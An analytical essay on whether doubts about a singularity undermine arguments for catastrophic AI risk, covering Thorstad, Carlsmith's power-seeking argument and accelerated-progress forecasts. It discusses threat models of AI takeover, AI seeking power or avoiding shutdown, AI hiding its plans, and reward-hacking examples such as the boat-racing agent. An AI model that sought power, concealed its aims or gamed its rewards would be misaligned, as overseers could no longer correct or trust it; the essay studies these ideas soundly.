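# What Doubts About an AI Singularity Still Undermine if Catastrophic Risk Remains

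## The singularity hypothesis and the risk arguments that do without it

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating, sustained rate until it exceeds humans by orders of magnitude and changes the course of history. The best-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) starts from this hypothesis. Critics find such growth implausible, but many people who fear AI reply that a catastrophe doesn't depend on it. Both could be right, in which case only some common beliefs about AI risk would keep their support.

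### From Good's argument to a claim about growth

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) gave the idea its classic form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

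This reasoning implies that each machine will be more intelligent than the last, but not by how much. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 10 percent, its successor adds 5 percent, the next adds 2.5 percent, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, yet intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point. If each generation adds a full 10 percent instead, intelligence grows a thousandfold after 73 generations. The outcome depends on how much each gain in intelligence increases design ability. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this in a 2010 paper with what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist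 of AI risk, also started from Good's passage and recast the issue as one about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment".

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes those growth rates. Following Amnon Eden and colleagues, he breaks any singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth accelerates, and a claim that the acceleration leads to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he disputes, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, and the discontinuity comes when these agents control humanity's future. Chalmers considered a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and other defenders of the hypothesis have set the minimum intelligence needed at a hundred to a thousand times the human level.

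### How strong the growth claim is

"Accelerating" growth can mean growth that speeds up in absolute terms or in relative terms. A quantity that rises from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 grows by twice as much the second time, but it doubles both times, so its relative growth is steady. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it accelerates only in absolute terms. Hyperbolic growth accelerates in both senses because its doubling time keeps shrinking. It approaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad compares how long a thousandfold gain would take under each pattern and finds very large differences. His figures for hyperbolic growth come from a model in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

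| Growth pattern | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2 percent a year | 35 years | almost 350 years |
| Exponential, doubling every two years | 2 years | 20 years |
| Hyperbolic, Bostrom's model | 7.5 months | 17.9 months (infinity at 18) |

Bostrom got this result from a formula in which the rate at which intelligence rises equals the quality-weighted design effort going into AI ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of making a further gain ("recalcitrance"). If effort rises in step with the system's intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom therefore also assumed that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves the difficulty of the next improvement. The figures in the table follow if human designers also keep up a constant effort. Intelligence *I*, starting at 1,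 then grows at the rate (1 + *I*) × *I*, with time scaled so that the humans alone would double it every 18 months. After 17 months the system is at only about 25 times its starting level, and the rest of the increase comes in the final month.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes an older argument from Yudkowsky that leads to the same pattern of growth. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers do the research, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will likely prevent a literal infinity. He reserves the word "singularity" for that literal case and uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. The hypothesis Thorstad criticizes is closer to Hutter's intelligence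 explosion, so pointing out that nothing physical becomes infinite is not enough to refute it.

The growth also has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. People who extrapolated the mid-century curve had the pace right but badly misjudged how long it would continue.

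### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad's growth-rate objection is that the growth these models assume is implausible and needs far stronger evidence than it has. He first argues that sustained growth of this kind has a low prior probability, so the burden of proof is on its defenders, who must do more than show that it is possible or that nothing rules it out.

He next argues that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries early and each later one requires more resources. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity roughly every two years, held between 1971 and 2014 only because industry kept adding labour and capital while research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold.

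A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process, whether it is a slow step in an algorithm or the construction of a chip factory. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the remaining tenth, the algorithm will never run more than ten times faster.

Physical limits close off other routes, since chips need energy, give off heat, and require factories that cost billions of dollars. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.

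Finally, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. Transistor counts in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad expects few readers to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

These objections most clearly weaken the hyperbolic models. Bostrom cited Moore's law to support his assumption that difficulty falls, reading it as steady doubling under roughly constant effort. The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity contradicts that reading, and under Bostrom's own formula, growth may not even be exponential if difficulty rises. Chalmers supported proportionality with one comparison, between Alan Turing and an average human. That comparison comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries still remained.

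The point about performance is weaker, because it depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are built so that every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so the same record looks linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, raise a related difficulty for the other side. If levels of intelligence can only be ranked, not multiplied, nobody can state the proportionality thesis. They still find the thesis less outlandish than it first seems, because the gains could come indirectly, through years of trial and error, and proportionality need hold only for enough steps to get far beyond humans. They judge that neither side has made a fully convincing case.

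Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, restates the bottleneck objection using a simulation of agents that make progress by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent picks better hypotheses but cannot shorten a test. In a "physical" setting, where tests took a hundred times longer than in a "digital" one, even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting. Because Luuk assumes that the length of a test is fixed, the simulation can show how much a bottleneck would slow progress, but not whether one exists. Luuk also accepts that the constraint is weaker for purely digital work, which matters because a good part of AI research is digital.

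For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that AI may come meaningfully close to the human level. He concludes that it would be inappropriate, at this time, to place substantial confidence in a singularity, but he does not say that one is physically impossible. Early on he remarks that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, but his five objections do not support a claim that strong.

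### Four meanings of "fast"

People who disagree about "fast AI" are often disagreeing about different things. *Arrival* is when human-level AI appears. *Pace* is how quickly AI improves after that. *Duration* is how long that pace lasts, and *extent* is how far beyond humans AI is when the pace slows.

These can combine in almost any way. Someone might expect human-level AI in two years with only gradual improvement afterwards, or expect it in 2100 with an explosion within a week of its arrival. The twentieth century's population growth had a high pace, a limited duration and a modest extent. Bostrom defines a "fast takeoff" as a passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it in minutes, hours or days. This definition specifies pace and extent but not the date of arrival.

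The growth-rate objection mainly concerns how long accelerating growth would last and how far it would go. Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns relies on small losses of research productivity compounding over many rounds of self-improvement. He concedes that the same loss may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. A reader can therefore accept all five objections and still expect a burst of faster progress that ends after a limited gain. The objection has even less bearing on when human-level AI will arrive, since Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach that level. Doubting a singularity is not by itself a reason to expect human-level AI later.

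### Where the singularity enters the classic argument

Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument for existential risk from AI. Split into single steps, Thorstad's reconstruction of it runs as follows.

1. Self-improving AI grows at an accelerating rate, and superintelligence emerges quickly. Bostrom thought a takeoff of minutes to days, or of months to years, the most likely.
2. On that timescale a single project is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world against all opposition.
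3. The superintelligence has "cognitive superpowers" that allow it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.
4. Almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so high intelligence is no guarantee of goals that are good for people.
5. Some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a wide variety of final goals (the instrumental convergence thesis), so an agent with badly aimed goals may well have reason to disempower humanity.
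6. Without significant corrective measures, humanity may soon suffer an existential catastrophe.

The singularity hypothesis is step 1, but it also supports steps 2 and 3. The pace of growth supports step 2, because if the leading project goes from human level to superintelligence in days, its rivals have no time to catch up. The extent of growth supports step 3, because only a system far beyond humans could plausibly have abilities that no human opposition could match. Steps 4 and 5 concern what an AI system would want, and they apply equally to a system that took forty years to build and one that appeared overnight. A reader who gives step 1 a low probability therefore loses the argument's main reason for thinking that an AI system could take over, but keeps all its reasons for thinking that one might want to.

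### The power-seeking argument

The alternative argument keeps the singularity argument's claims about AI motives and replaces the rest. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, sets it out as six claims about the world by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power (scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over humans would do for those plans.
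2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with high impact (Carlsmith's yardstick is more than a trillion dollars of damage in total).
5. The problem grows until AI systems have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
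6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six premises being true at about 5 percent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He called the original figure highly unstable, and the structure of his argument matters more here than the number.

At least five of the six claims do not need a singularity. The first requires systems better than the best humans at some tasks, which is far less than systems a thousand times more intelligent at everything. It doesn't specify who or what improves the systems, or how quickly. The incentives in the second are ordinary ones such as profit, military advantage and the wish to cure diseases. The third rests on the difficulty of controlling goals, which researchers have already seen in small examples. Developers rewarded one system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to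 steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The fourth adds only that systems with such defects encounter situations in which seeking power serves their goals, and the sixth is a judgement about value.

A singularity would help the most with the remaining claim, the fifth. Carlsmith points to hacking, money, computing power, automated factories, human labour and social influence as ways AI systems could gain power, but he stresses that getting from seeking power to holding it is far from trivial. He thinks many roughly matched, competing systems could together leave humans with no say without any one of them winning, just as chimpanzees are powerless although no single human or institution rules the world. He distinguishes five takeoff scenarios that people tend to merge: rapid escalation, a break with past trends, one actor far in the lead, an explosion driven by AI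 feedback, and a single system improving itself. He thinks each can make an important difference, but that serious risk can arise without any of them, and he assumes none.

Bales and colleagues arrange the same material as four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could end in catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such systems. Their answer to the second question, which names three routes to power, shows most clearly what a singularity contributes. AI systems might be far more capable than people at the tasks that bring power. They might be very numerous, since copying software is cheap, and cooperate. Or people might hand power to them because they are useful, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. A singularity would be one reason to expect the extreme capability on the first route. The other two routes don't require such capability,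 which is why Bales and colleagues can treat the singularity hypothesis as a separate argument.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, links his growth-rate objection to Carlsmith's opening claim, listing it among possible challenges to the idea that people could build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. But Carlsmith's wording of that claim sets a lower bar. The power to disempower humanity first appears in his fifth claim, which is the one that doubts about growth give some reason to question.

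In the main argument of his 2026 paper, Thorstad accepts that power would be useful for many goals but denies that this makes agents likely to pursue it to the point of catastrophe. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Defenders of the power-seeking argument would have to answer this objection even if a singularity were certain, because it has nothing to do with growth. Thorstad commends the attempt to argue for existential risk without a singularity, but he thinks its proponents still have more to show about takeover, capability and timing.

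If the power-seeking argument succeeds but a singularity is improbable, catastrophe remains possible. However, people have drawn four other conclusions from the prospect of an intelligence explosion, and the power-seeking argument does not automatically provide new grounds for them. Doubts about a singularity can make these conclusions less probable or less well argued for without showing that they are false. The first is that action is extremely urgent, because an explosion could follow soon after the first capable systems. The second is that there will be few chances to correct mistakes, because growth over days or weeks leaves no time to learn from the failures of weaker systems. The third is that one AI system or one group could take over alone, which depends on the lead that explosive growth would give to whoever got there first. The fourth is that the far future depends on a short dangerous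 period, after which existential risk stays low for good if humanity survives.

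## What the surviving arguments still have to show

In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's classic argument, explosive growth explains why one AI system would be far ahead of its rivals, why it would be powerful enough to defeat humanity, and why the danger is close. Thorstad ends his 2024 paper by pointing out that people who argue for existential risk without a singularity have to explain each of these in some other way.

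### Takeover, capability and urgency

Some of the surviving arguments still have to show that AI could form a singleton. Bostrom accepted that if superintelligence emerges slowly, other projects have more time to compete for power, and humanity has more time to learn about the technology and react. If AI takes ten years to go from human level to far beyond it, for example, competitors can build similar systems, governments can write rules, and customers can find out what goes wrong. Carlsmith doesn't have to show that a singleton could form, because he thinks many roughly matched systems could disempower humanity without one. But he then has to explain how they would win, which depends on their capabilities.

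Thorstad presses Carlsmith hardest on capability. Bostrom gave his superintelligence "cognitive superpowers", whereas Carlsmith relies on more mundane strengths, which Thorstad lists as hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad says that it will take "much more sustained and detailed argument" to show how these could lead to an existential catastrophe. In particular, he complains that Carlsmith doesn't argue at any length that these strengths would enable AI to disempower humanity permanently by 2070. The harms that are easy to imagine an AI system causing, such as a financial disaster, manipulation or a misfired weapon, fall far short of destroying humanity or permanently curtailing its potential.

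Citing the philosopher Toby Ord, he says there is growing agreement that even if someone deliberately used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone, the result would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If that is right, "access to weapons" can't be enough by itself to cause one.

The comparison works better against predictions of extinction than against Carlsmith's prediction of disempowerment. Survivors of a bombing can rebuild, but AI systems seeking to keep power could continue to obstruct them. Such systems could also take away humanity's say over its future without killing most people. In addition, Carlsmith asks how likely disempowerment is if AI systems already seek power and do enormous damage, and those conditions make it more likely. Still, neither point explains how AI systems would get from the listed powers to permanent control, and Thorstad is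 right that someone has to explain this.

Rapid economic change would not by itself give AI the power to overpower humanity. In the online discussion of Harris's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which condenses Thorstad's paper, Harris distinguished AI that can do most economically useful tasks from AI that can overpower all humans despite any resistance. Commenter Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed an intermediate case in which the economy grows more than tenfold within a decade, which he thought was compatible with humans "remaining easily and robustly in control". A commenter on an earlier digest, *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, raised the more worrying possibility that AI systems together might do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than all humans, even if no single system is orders of magnitude smarter than a human. That could be a source of power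 without superpowers, though the commenter did not explain how it would lead to control.

The surviving arguments still have to show that the threat is urgent. Thorstad says that if the threat is distant, safety research on today's systems may be largely irrelevant by the time it arrives. Safety methods for expert systems, which reasoned by logical rules, might be of little use for today's deep learning, and today's methods might be no more useful for whatever comes next. It might also make sense to leave the work to future generations, who will know more, have more money and, if all goes well, have fewer other urgent problems, such as extreme poverty, to spend it on.

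Thorstad introduces each hurdle with the words "insofar as", so they apply only to people who expect slower emergence, less powerful agents or more distant threats. Someone can hold one of these expectations without the others. For example, a person who expects human-level AI in three years, then only gradual improvement, has to explain how AI could take over but can easily explain why the problem is urgent. The point about urgency therefore needs a separate argument about timing.

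### The same doubt about hopeful forecasts

Many people have hoped for a singularity. Ray Kurzweil predicted that it would reverse ageing, end hunger and poverty, and make even death solvable. A young Yudkowsky founded an institute to bring it about sooner. Thorstad identifies two practical questions that depend on such forecasts.

One decision that depends on the timing of a singularity is whether to pay for brain scanning or cryonic freezing, in the hope that later technology will "upload" the preserved mind to a computer. Preservation is expensive, and a longer wait makes it more likely that the preservation fails, a better method replaces it, or the company storing the remains goes out of business. Some people think preserving a living body would give better results, but both procedures are fatal. Someone who expects a singularity soon might accept the expense and risks, which are much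 harder to justify if they expect slower progress.

The other concerns windfall clauses, which would bind technology companies to redistribute profits above a certain level. On leading theories of economic growth, rapid technological progress through AI leads to runaway growth. A few companies would then collect most of the gains, and people competing with AI for work might be unable to demand even subsistence wages. Thorstad thinks windfall clauses deserve "herculean efforts" today if a singularity is coming. If progress is slower, he still considers them important, but less urgent and less valuable.

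### How much support a doubt removes

A rule of probability makes this kind of loss precise. Let *S* be the singularity hypothesis and *C* any conclusion that people have drawn from it. Then

P(C) = P(C given S) × P(S) + P(C given not-S) × P(not-S).

The probability of the conclusion is an average of its probability if a singularity is coming and its probability if one is not, weighted by how likely each case is. Doubt about the singularity shifts weight from the first probability to the second.

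In an invented example, someone's credence in a singularity (the probability they give it) falls from 0.5 to 0.05. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.3 with a singularity and 0.1 without one, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI system at 0.2 with a singularity and 0.01 without one. Their overall probability of catastrophe then falls from 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.20 to 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.11.

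| Claim | Chance with a singularity | Chance without | Total when P(S) = 0.5 | Total when P(S) = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Takeover by one system | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.105 | about 0.02 |

The same doubt roughly halves the probability of catastrophe and removes about four fifths of the probability of a takeover by one system. Both probabilities fall by about nine percentage points, but catastrophe has another source of probability, while takeover by one system has almost none. If every such takeover would be a catastrophe, this person used to think that takeovers made up just over half of the danger, and now thinks they make up less than a fifth. They should still worry about AI, but mostly about catastrophes other than a takeover by one system.

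The result depends heavily on P(C given not-S), the chance of catastrophe without a singularity. If this person had put it at 0.02 instead of 0.1, their doubts about a singularity would cut the total chance of catastrophe from 0.16 to 0.034, a drop of 79 percent. At 0.25, the total would fall only from 0.275 to about 0.25, or 8 percent. If they thought catastrophe equally likely with or without a singularity, they could stop believing in a singularity entirely without becoming any less worried.

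The growth-rate objection is a reason to lower P(S), but it doesn't help us estimate how dangerous the world would be if S were false. Thorstad's hurdles are relevant to that estimate because they are reasons to think that nobody has yet justified a high number, though they don't show that the right number is low.

A person can agree with Thorstad that a singularity is unlikely and still find that it is the main way one system could take over. If credence in a singularity falls to 0.05, it still contributes 0.01 to the chance of such a takeover, which is about half of the remaining chance. It contributes 0.015 to the chance of catastrophe, about a seventh of the total.

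### Small probabilities and large stakes

A low credence matters even more when the stakes would be much higher if the unlikely claim were true. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell has argued that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, however low they are otherwise. He was defending the hypothesis that humanity is in a short period of unusual danger, but the same reasoning applies to a singularity. Suppose a safety programme would do 100 units of good if a singularity is coming and 1 unit if not. The singularity scenario would account for 84 percent of the programme's expected value at a credence of 0.05, but only about 1 percent at a credence of one in ten thousand.

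Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to this way of defending strong claims because people can always name more unlikely hypotheses with enormous stakes. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He says he might put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Competing stories about the long-term future can't all be true, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. In his view, anyone who gives one of them as much as 1 percent needs to argue for that figure.

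He also thinks that repeating this move weakens the case further. Each time a defender falls back on a 1 percent chance, the expected value of their proposal drops by two orders of magnitude. If a case depends on six independent claims, each with a 1 percent chance of being true, all six have a one in a trillion chance of being true. Thorstad is writing a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, around this idea. It is meant to combine many ordinary objections to the view that shaping the far future matters most. Each objection is meant to lower that view's estimates by some orders of magnitude, and the book doesn't claim that any single one is fatal.

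Yetter-Chappell replied under the post that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1 percent to illustrate how expected value works, and that he finds the danger hypothesis far more credible than the carols. He also pointed out that an earlier paper of Thorstad's had moved from "probably false" to doubts about the importance of reducing existential risk, although a claim can be probably false and still dominate the calculation. Yetter-Chappell is right that this doesn't follow, but the result still depends on which probability is used, and his point doesn't settle that. On the singularity, Thorstad concludes only that substantial confidence would be inappropriate at this time. Credences of 5 percent and one in ten thousand both fit that conclusion, and in the invented programme above they lead to opposite views of what matters most.

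### Unsupported conclusions and false ones

In the abstract of his November 2022 working paper, Thorstad wrote that the singularity hypothesis rests on "implausible growth assumptions", but the published abstract has "undersupported" in place of "implausible". An implausible claim is probably untrue, whereas an undersupported claim may be true even though nobody has given good enough reasons to believe it.

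If the arguments for a singularity fail, Thorstad can conclude that a singularity is improbable, because he holds that such an extraordinary claim stays improbable until strong evidence arrives. This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to every conclusion people have drawn from the singularity hypothesis. For example, the suggestion that powerful AI might leave few chances to correct mistakes is not extraordinary. If the best-known argument for it fails, its probability returns to what it would have been without that argument, which could be quite high or quite low.

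Jaime Sevilla, commenting on Harris's summary, objected that growth can accelerate even when ideas are getting much harder to find. Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle. He had listed them as one of five reasons for doubt, and had then asked for an argument strong enough to overcome all five. Another commenter asked what evidence would convince him, "short of us stumbling into the situation under discussion". That is a fair question about the three hurdles too. Nobody can demonstrate a takeover in advance, so the evidence demanded has to be something that models, experiments on weaker systems and detailed scenarios could provide.

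Other readers have replied that the risk argument never depended on a singularity. One wrote on a forum that agents don't have to improve themselves recursively to be smart enough to pursue bad goals and seek power. Thorstad answered that he wasn't telling anyone to stop worrying about such arguments, which are separate from the ones in his paper and need separate treatment. He added that a person can accept that the case is harder to make without a singularity and take no stance on whether somebody can make it. The reply is therefore compatible with his paper.

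David Thorstad described two common reactions to his work in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety. Some people retreat to a "weak singularity hypothesis", the view that AI will keep improving until it reaches general intelligence, but that its progress won't accelerate or take it orders of magnitude beyond humans. He is happy for them to make that claim if they admit it is new. He has more sympathy for people who have become less convinced of a singularity and worry about AI for other reasons. He warned that both groups can start assuming a singularity again without noticing. He gave the example of people who reject the singularity but still expect AI to become so intelligent so quickly that it will protect humanity from every other danger. Without a singularity, he said, they have to explain where those powers would come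 from.

### The separate question of motives

Thorstad treats the power-seeking argument separately in his 2026 paper on instrumental convergence, where he compares pursuing power to robbing a bank. He distinguishes three claims that writers on AI risk often treat as one. *Goal realization* says that some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* says that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* says that they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The power-seeking argument depends on the last claim, but he thinks its defenders mostly offer evidence for the two weaker ones.

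The usual informal argument is that developers will deploy AI systems with misaligned goals, and that such systems would seek power. But misalignment comes in degrees. An AI system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system must care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care so much about something else that disempowering them seems worth it. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in smaller ways. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another, meant to open chests with keys, began collecting the keys. But he argues that these were simple systems, and that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require.

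Thorstad expects systems that have learned from vast amounts of text to do better, because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer fast, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because it shows that the model can give the right answer when asked, not that it would act on that answer unprompted. Thorstad notes in the same paper that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have little to gain from revealing its plans.

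His criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues studied an idealized agent that can shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms, each with several states it can move between. Of the different ways to assign the same rewards to the states, at least as many favour the room with more options as favour the room with fewer, and the fewest favour shutdown. From this they conjectured that agents making optimal choices will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

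Thorstad replaces the shutdown state in this world with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting implies that most agents will go there. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make such agents harmless. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. But then the number of states is poor evidence of what an agent will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown. An agent also acts on the goals it has, so one that values being shut down above everything else will shut down, however many other assignments of the same rewards would have led it to stay on.

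Anyone who finds this convincing should think catastrophe less likely, but for reasons unrelated to growth. In the invented example above, if doubts about motives halve the chance of catastrophe both with a singularity (from 0.3 to 0.15) and without one (from 0.1 to 0.05), the total chance also halves, whatever credence the person gives to a singularity. It falls from 0.20 to 0.10 for someone whose credence is 0.5, and from 0.11 to 0.055 for someone whose credence is 0.05.

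## The view that a short burst of fast progress would be enough

Many people who worry about AI expect a bounded acceleration, a burst of faster progress that ends after a limited gain and falls far short of a singularity. They think this would be enough to justify all four conclusions, even without a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person. If AI packed ten years of change into one, people would need to prepare early and would have little time to learn from mistakes. A developer six months ahead could have a lead equal to five years at the old pace, and decisions made in a hurry could shape the far future.

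MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. History would take the same course if people also thought and negotiated ten times faster, but people and institutions don't speed up along with technology. They suggest that a better comparison is a century in which technology arrives on schedule but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, who helped negotiate the end of the missile crisis and thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

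This argument is about how fast things change compared with how fast people make decisions, and it applies at any level of machine intelligence high enough to do research. It therefore supports the first two conclusions (urgency and few chances to correct mistakes) more directly than the third, because a decade of fast progress for everyone doesn't by itself put one group ahead.

### A century of progress in ten years

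MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for acceleration on how much research AI could do. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers needed to match it, and estimate that it would grow about 25-fold a year at the rates they observed in early 2025. This is because each year developers need about a tenth as much computation to run a model of a given ability, and have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run models on. Once AI contributes as much research as all humans together, total research effort starts to grow at AI's rate instead of ours.

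*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also includes a conservative scenario, in which AI matches human researchers only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI doesn't enter a loop of improving its own software. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade. The forum post announcing the paper presents as a main finding that very rapid technological development doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement.

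To turn research effort into progress, they use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and the negative exponent accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If research effort grows 4 percent a year, technology eventually grows 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year, roughly what rich economies are used to. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold and then grow 40 percent a year, which is a 620-fold increase over ten years. A ten-millionfold increase is far more than enough, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would produce over three hundred years of progress in the decade.

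The calculation therefore already includes diminishing returns. Its weaker assumption is that the exponent of 0.75 holds however many researchers there are. Some research has to happen in sequence, and beyond a certain point extra researchers can only wait for experiments to finish. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-millionfold increase in effort raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year, about thirteenfold. They concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear", especially since this formula ignores ideas getting harder to find. Growth reaches 19.6 percent only at the end of the decade. Averaged over the ten years as effort climbs, it is about seven times the usual rate, which gives about seventy years of progress in ten. That would still be an enormous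 burst, but accounting for ideas getting harder to find would shrink it further.

Research also needs laboratories, materials and patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials take as long as ever. They also expect abundant AI labour to design much better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and get more out of old data. The argument about averages works for counting discoveries, but a particular product needs every step of its development, including the slow ones. Even after a century's worth of progress in computational biology, a new medicine would still have to be tested on patients, and their bodies would take as long to respond as they do now.

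### Accelerated growth and accelerating growth

Thorstad distinguished between *accelerating* and *accelerated* growth in his online exchange with Jaime Sevilla, who had argued that AI could make economies grow up to ten times faster. Growth is accelerating if its rate keeps rising, and accelerated if its rate has jumped to a higher level. An economy that goes from 2 percent growth a year to 20 percent and stays there has accelerated growth, and its output rises exponentially. The singularity hypothesis requires accelerating growth, so Thorstad doesn't count a tenfold jump as evidence for it.

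MacAskill and Moorhouse define a "century in a decade" as progress at ten times the usual rate, and constant growth of 12.5 percent a year would meet that definition. This is accelerated growth, and a person can reject everything Thorstad rejects and still believe it will happen.

Measurements of AI progress so far also look more like a jump. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. MacAskill and Moorhouse cited METR's finding that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A thousandfold increase takes almost six years at the old rate and about two and a half at the new one. But if the doubling time stays at 89 days, growth is still exponential, and each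 further thousandfold increase also takes about two and a half years.

Growth would be hyperbolic if, for example, each doubling took two thirds as long as the last. If the first took 89 days, the next would take 59, 40, 26 and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 267 days. Two doubling times, one from an early period and one from a later one, aren't enough to distinguish this pattern from a single jump. Several in a row could be, but METR's measure is reaching its limits. A correction in March 2026 cut the results for recent models by up to 20 percent, and by May METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

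Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reported that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then, the best score has risen at a steady 14 to 15 points a year, in data that run to September 2026.

Neither measure separates AI's contribution from that of other inputs that have grown. The computation used in leading training runs, for example, has increased about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. A faster trend could come from more chips and staff, without any help from AI. To predict whether a burst would keep accelerating, researchers need to know how strongly better AI speeds up AI research.

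### The software feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether progress would speed up or die away if AI became able to do every task in AI research and development and the stock of computer chips stayed fixed from then on. AI could then improve only through better software, which includes training methods, data and the tools built around a model.

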